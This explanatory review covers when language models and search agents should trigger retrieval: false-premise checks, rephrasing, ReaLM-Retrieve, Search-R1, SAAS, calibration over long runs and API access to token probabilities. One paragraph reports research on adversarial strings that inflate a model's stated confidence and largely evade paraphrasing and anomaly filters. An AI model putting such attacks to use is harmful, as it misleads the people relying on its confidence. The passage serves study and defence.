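False alarms matter because most questions have no false premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. If 1,000 questions had one premise each, a checker with the web search results for Syn-QA² would reject about 122 of the 130 false premises, but also 206 of the 870 true ones, so 63% of its objections would be mistaken. With the rates for cancer questions, that share would be 83%. False alarms would be more common for questions with several premises. If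 a question had three true premises and the checker accepted each with a probability of 0.763, all three would pass only 44% of the time.

Wang and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted false-premise and ordinary questions by how common each kind is. If 13% of questions have false premises, a method that gains 2 points on those questions is worse overall if it loses more than 0.3 points on ordinary ones. Answering directly without any premise check scored best on this measure. The 13% figure is approximate because it comes from 100 questions, and Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law.

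Wagner similarly found that a model prompted to check premises wrongly challenged 57% of sound questions. Running the check only when a classifier of the model's internal state detected a likely false premise tripled the share of challenges that were correct. If the classifier were instead used as a filter strict enough that models answered fewer than 15% of false-premise questions, four of the models could answer only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

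A premise check could be more useful as a search trigger than as a reason to correct the user. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary search instead of a mistaken correction. For the floppy disk question, the system could search for the capacities of both devices and correct the user only if a passage contradicts the premise. If it finds nothing about the premise, it could answer normally and say that it couldn't confirm the premise. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it would still require a check that can distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence.

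### Neutral rephrasing

Rephrasing a question may reveal an error caused by its wording. Kim and colleagues call a question a "semantic illusion" if a model gets it wrong in its original form but right in at least one equivalent form. If the model gets every version wrong without expressing doubt, they call the error a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, wrong answers that change at random.

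Rephrasing a question can help with semantic illusions, but getting the right answer from one version doesn't show which answer to trust. If four versions produce the same wrong answer and one produces the right answer, a majority vote selects the wrong one, so the disagreement is more useful as a reason to search.

When a question has a false premise, the new wording also has to remove that premise. The paraphrase "What makes floppy disks hold more than USB drives?" still assumes that floppy disks hold more, while "Which holds more, a floppy disk or a USB drive?" gives the model a chance to contradict the premise. A question that invites a misconception may contain no assumption to remove, which could help explain why paraphrasing within one model did poorly on TruthfulQA in the tests of Rowen.

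Paraphrasing was also a weak defence against attacks on stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested it on Llama-3-8B against attack strings that resembled ordinary language. When the model reasoned before answering TruthfulQA questions, paraphrasing lowered its average confidence by 5.2 points on normal prompts and by 24.0 points on attacked ones. On StrategyQA, with no reasoning and no attack, it raised confidence by 24.8 points. A threshold set on the original wording would no longer work as intended. Filters that look for unusual text usually missed most of the attacked prompts.

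### Scoring without the added text

A system that can identify which text came from its operator can remove that text before measuring confidence. It would answer using the full prompt, then compute the probability of that answer given only the question. Suppose the answer is "Lyon", with a probability of 0.95 under an instruction to sound certain but only 0.40 without it. The system would take 0.40 as its confidence and search. If it can't get the probability of a given answer, it could sample several answers to the question alone and count how many are "Lyon".

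Bakman and colleagues did not test this, but they found that many of the scores rank answers better when the prompt doesn't ask for confidence. The extra scoring pass would take time on every question. Its scores would also be misleading if it left out information the model needs, such as an earlier message that explains who "he" is.

A system can remove added text only if it knows what was added. In the attacks that Fastowski and colleagues studied, the attacker changed the question before it reached the model. Removing text also can't fix a user's own false premise, because the premise is part of the question.

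A system could also combine several signals, so that one instruction is less likely to distort them all. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to fit a weighted combination of their scores. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the rejection ratio from 0.78 for the best single score to 0.82 on trivia, and from 0.72 to 0.75 on mathematics. They did not test the combination with the instruction to sound confident, and combining signals can't help when all of them depend on the same false premise.

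## Reasoning models and agents that choose when to search

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, often for thousands of tokens, and many can call a search tool during that process. Both abilities make confidence harder to use as a trigger for search. The final answer can have high token probabilities because the reasoning has already stated it, and the model may choose when to search without any rule that a designer can adjust.

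Suppose a model reasons about one question ten times. Six attempts end in "Lyon" and four in "Paris", and each time the answer has a probability of 0.99, because the sentence before it has already named the city. The probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is an average over every line of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

The token probabilities of the final answer give only $P(a\mid q,r)$, the probability of the answer given the question and the one line of reasoning that the model wrote. This probability is 0.99, while the probability of "Lyon" estimated from the ten attempts is about 0.6. Ma and colleagues saw this effect in short solutions to mathematics problems, and it probably also occurs in longer reasoning.

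Sampling several complete attempts avoids the problem but multiplies the computation. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a model that wrote an average of 8,432 tokens per question when it couldn't search. Ten attempts would take about 84,000 tokens. At the price the paper uses for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, ten attempts would cost about 18 cents, compared with about 2 cents for one. The alternative is to measure the model's doubt during a single attempt, before it reaches its answer.

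### Measuring doubt between reasoning steps

Guo and colleagues built ReaLM-Retrieve, which can start a search in the middle of the reasoning:

1. A small classifier finds where one step of the reasoning ends, using words such as "therefore" and changes of topic. A step averages 127 tokens, or five to six sentences.
2. The system computes an uncertainty score for that step.
3. A small trained network reads the score, the question, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches. If its output exceeds 0.65, the system searches.
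4. The system adds the most relevant sentences after the finished step, and the model continues from there.

The uncertainty score combines three signals:

$$U = 0.40\,S + 0.35\,E + 0.25\,D$$

$S$ is the model's stated uncertainty about its current conclusion. $E$ is high when the names in the step are ambiguous or poorly covered in the document collection. $D$ measures disagreement among three alternative continuations, which the system samples only at steps that seem important. None of the three requires token probabilities. The researchers used a separate set of questions to choose weights that would make the score correlate with the benefit of retrieval, and the correlation was 0.72.

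One test question asked for the director of the Best Picture winner from 1989, but identified the year only as the one when the Berlin Wall came down. The model recalled the year with a stated uncertainty of 0.31, and the system did not search. After the model named *Driving Miss Daisy*, $S$ was 0.68 and $E$ was 0.81, which gives a score of 0.56 before $D$ adds anything. The system searched there, and once more for the director. (Guo and colleagues count the result as correct, although the ceremony held in 1989 gave the award to *Rain Man*.)

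The table shows F1 scores for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with searches per question in brackets.

| When the system searches | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Once, before reasoning | 59.4 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| After each sentence (IRCoT) | 65.4 (3.4) | 67.9 (4.1) | 66.2 (3.8) |
| Low token probability (FLARE) | 62.3 (2.8) | 65.4 (3.2) | 63.7 (2.9) |
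| When the model chooses (Search-R1) | 66.8 (2.4) | 69.2 (2.7) | 67.4 (2.5) |
| Between steps (ReaLM-Retrieve) | 71.2 (1.8) | 71.8 (1.9) | 69.7 (1.7) |

Timing seems to have mattered much more here than it did for FLARE. When the researchers replaced the uncertainty score with random values, the system still made 1.8 searches per MuSiQue question, but F1 fell from 71.2 to 62.7. Worse queries may explain part of that loss, since a search at the wrong moment also bases its query on the wrong piece of reasoning. Removing stated uncertainty alone lowered F1 by 2.8 points, removing $E$ lowered it by 2.1, and removing $D$ lowered it by 0.9.

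ReaLM-Retrieve had the advantage of nearly 20,000 training examples, while IRCoT and FLARE need none. A version trained on HotpotQA still scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, above IRCoT, so the trigger also worked on a different dataset. But the two datasets are similar, since both consist of questions that need several facts from Wikipedia.

A drawback of the second signal is that a high $E$ can mean the collection contains little about a name, which is when a search is least likely to find anything. Of 847 questions that the system failed, 43% needed information missing from the collection. Another 31% failed because a search interrupted the model while it was still exploring possibilities, and the remaining 26% failed because of poor queries.

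Guo and colleagues report that computing the steps and scores adds only 8% to the reasoning time, but their figures for reasoning length are inconsistent. In their check of the step classifier, MuSiQue reasoning averaged 8.7 steps of 127 tokens each, or about 1,100 tokens, whereas the system's reasoning in the main test averaged 9,489 tokens. If steps in the main test were also 127 tokens long, there would be about 75 of them, and asking for a confidence level after each one would take more time than the classifier check suggests.

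### Search-R1 learns when to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide when to search, without a separate trigger. The prompt tells the model to reason first and, if it lacks some knowledge, to call a search engine by writing a query between two markers. The program runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue, until the model answers or reaches a turn limit.

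Reinforcement learning then changes when the model writes a query. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The reward does not depend on how often the model searched or how confident it was. Jin and colleagues tested this on seven datasets and report relative improvements over other retrieval methods of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

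The model still has a threshold in a loose sense, because it assigns a probability to the marker that opens a query. But training sets that probability, and a designer can't interpret it as the chance that an answer is wrong or adjust it for a new kind of question.

The earlier rule can be used to predict when a model trained with this reward will search. This reward does not penalize searching, so *c* is 0. With *f* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold for the chance of error drops from 0.25 to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. If searching never turned a right answer into a wrong one, *b* would also be 0, and the model would gain by searching whenever its chance of error was above 0.

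### Too many searches and too few

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers only. By step 50 of training, the agent searched in almost every attempt. Redundant searches, made after it already had enough evidence, rose to about half of the total. Meanwhile, the share of questions it could have answered without searching grew from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

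A fixed penalty for every search caused the opposite problem. The agent stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

SAAS sets the search penalty separately for each question. During training, the model attempts the question several times with search and several times without. If enough attempts succeed without search, the model loses some reward for every search. If only the attempts with search succeed, it loses reward only for searches beyond the smallest number that a successful attempt needed. Wrong answers get no search penalty, so the model can't earn more reward by guessing quickly. Comparing the two sets of attempts directly estimates how much retrieval helps, and Tang and colleagues repeat the comparison as the model's knowledge changes.

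The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, with searches per question in brackets. HiPRAG is another trained agent, rewarded for making informative searches.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Average, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Search-R1 | 68.3 (1.11) | 45.6 (1.24) | 42.9 (1.25) |
| HiPRAG | 74.0 (2.04) | 56.0 (1.96) | 49.8 (2.19) |
| SAAS | 74.0 (0.56) | 47.8 (0.74) | 48.7 (0.97) |

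On TriviaQA, SAAS matched HiPRAG with about a quarter of the searches. On Natural Questions, SAAS scored 8.2 points lower, so some of the searches it learned to skip would probably have been useful.

Search agents can also search too little. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual steps of Search-R1 and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, on questions that need several facts. For each search, they had the model answer the same sub-question from memory and the text so far. For each step without a search, they checked whether the information the model gave was right.

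| Agent | Searches it could have skipped | Wrong steps among those without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63.0% |

The second column overstates how often the models failed to search when they needed to, because some wrong steps contain faulty reasoning that no document would correct. Even so, the figures suggest that the models' searches are aimed, to some extent, at questions they can't answer alone. Search-R1 could have answered 28% of the sub-questions it searched for, but it was right in 66% of the steps where it didn't search. For R1-Searcher, the shares were 20% and 37%.

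Wu and colleagues also measured confidence in each search by the lowest token probability in the query. Among five attempts at each question, those with more confident queries were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model further, rewarding a correct answer only if every token in its queries had a probability above 0.4. Average exact match was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% after the same training without the confidence condition. Of the steps without a search, 34.7% were wrong instead of 42.0%, while the share of avoidable searches hardly changed.

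Query probability is a doubtful measure of whether a model can recognize when it needs to search, because it also depends on how predictable the wording is. In the paper's example, the trained model's query copied the user's question almost word for word and had a confidence of 0.99. Copied words are easy to predict, as Kook and colleagues found with retrieved documents. The training may have improved the queries more than the model's ability to judge what it knows.

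### How doubt builds up over a long run

An agent that searches, reads and plans over many steps can be well calibrated at each step but badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 95% chance of being right at each of ten steps. The chance that all ten succeed still depends on how the errors are spread across runs. It is 60% if the errors are independent, 95% if they all fall in the same runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one.

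Lin and colleagues prove that an agent whose confidence is calibrated at each step may not be calibrated over a whole run, and that the size of this gap depends on how correlated the errors are. An agent's errors tend to be correlated because each step builds on text it wrote earlier. Some uncertainty also comes from outside the model. For example, a search engine may return an outdated page, which the model can't detect by examining its own confidence.

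The experiments used four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared late. For example, an agent might always state 80% confidence but succeed in 90% of cases judged early and 70% of those judged late. With equal numbers of early and late cases, its average success rate is also 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though it is 10 points too confident when it is about to answer.

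A trigger for a long run therefore needs a threshold that depends on the stage of the run, and it needs to act before the run ends. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to step in during a run should depend on whether doing so would change the outcome. For a search, that change is the retrieval benefit, which an agent's confidence in its eventual success does not measure.

### Which models still return token probabilities

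OpenAI and Google have withdrawn token probabilities from most of their recent reasoning models.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | not available |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | available |
| Google Gemini 3 models | not available |

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has not supported token probabilities since its release in September. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless they turn reasoning off, which only GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow. OpenAI's reasoning models have long had this restriction. In a forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had to drop token probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to score confidence.

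*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Within about a year, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post by the developer J_Kvt on Google's forum, reported that they had disappeared. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intentional.

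It is less certain whether the companies' newest models provide token probabilities. OpenAI did not mention them when it announced GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and the reply on Google's forum covered only Gemini 3. For Anthropic, the best evidence is the July test by Sah and colleagues, who got no usable token probabilities from any of the three companies' models. Designers who run an open model themselves can still read its token probabilities.

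Without token probabilities, a designer can use the model's stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, or refusals to decide when to search. Sampling is harder to control on GPT-6 Astra, which also rejects custom randomness settings. A designer could instead score a short draft from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, much as TARG does, but the score would reflect Luna's knowledge rather than a stronger model's.

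Step-level signals also require the text of the reasoning, which developers can't always see. Guo and colleagues report that ReaLM-Retrieve scored 68.9 on MuSiQue with OpenAI's o1, compared with 71.2 with DeepSeek-R1. For models that can't state their confidence partway through, the system estimates it from the wording of each step. But OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning from developers, and Guo and colleagues don't explain what text the system used instead.

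### Google's adjustable search threshold

Google once let developers set a threshold for when Gemini would search, a feature it called dynamic retrieval. Gemini scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to benefit from a search, and searched if the score reached the threshold. The default was 0.3, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*.

The score was closer to an estimate of retrieval benefit than to confidence in an answer, since the model hadn't yet answered. In Google's examples, a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13 and a question about the latest Formula 1 winner scored 0.97. A request for a toy suggestion for a two-year-old scored 0.36, enough to trigger a search at the default threshold, although Google described the request as not needing one. Google advised developers to collect typical queries, sort them by score and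 pick their own threshold.

Current models no longer have that control. Only Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 supported it, according to Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search*, and neither is on Google's present list of models that can search. Developers now switch on a search tool, and the model decides whether to search, writes the queries and adds the citations. Old settings can fail without warning, because the current software converts the old search setting to the new tool but drops its threshold, according to Agno's *Grounding with Gemini*, a guide to a third-party toolkit.

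With Gemini 3, Google charges for each search query the model decides to run, so a designer pays for unnecessary searches. A designer can still build a confidence threshold outside the model, for instance by sampling several answers and switching on the search tool only when they disagree, though the model can still decide not to use the tool.

### What the guessing figures measure

A refusal is another sign of doubt, and detecting it doesn't require token probabilities. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

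Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its October comparison, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates measure how willing a model is to answer when it might be wrong, and they can differ greatly between two models with equally good internal signals. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence on 40 questions, 50% on 30 and 10% on another 30. The table shows three rules for when it answers.

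| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| At 50% confidence or more | 51 | 19 | 30 | 39% | 32 |
| At 90% confidence only | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

The model's confidence and AUROC are the same in every row. A model with no useful signal could get a rate of 0% by declining every question. The last column resembles the main AA-Omniscience score, in which Artificial Analysis rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The second and third rules tie in that column, although one gives 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones.

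The hallucination rates matter for a system that searches whenever the model declines to answer. On questions like those in the test, such a system would leave 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures unchecked, but only 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's. It might also run many unnecessary searches with Argon, since the model may decline questions it would have answered correctly, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure how many.
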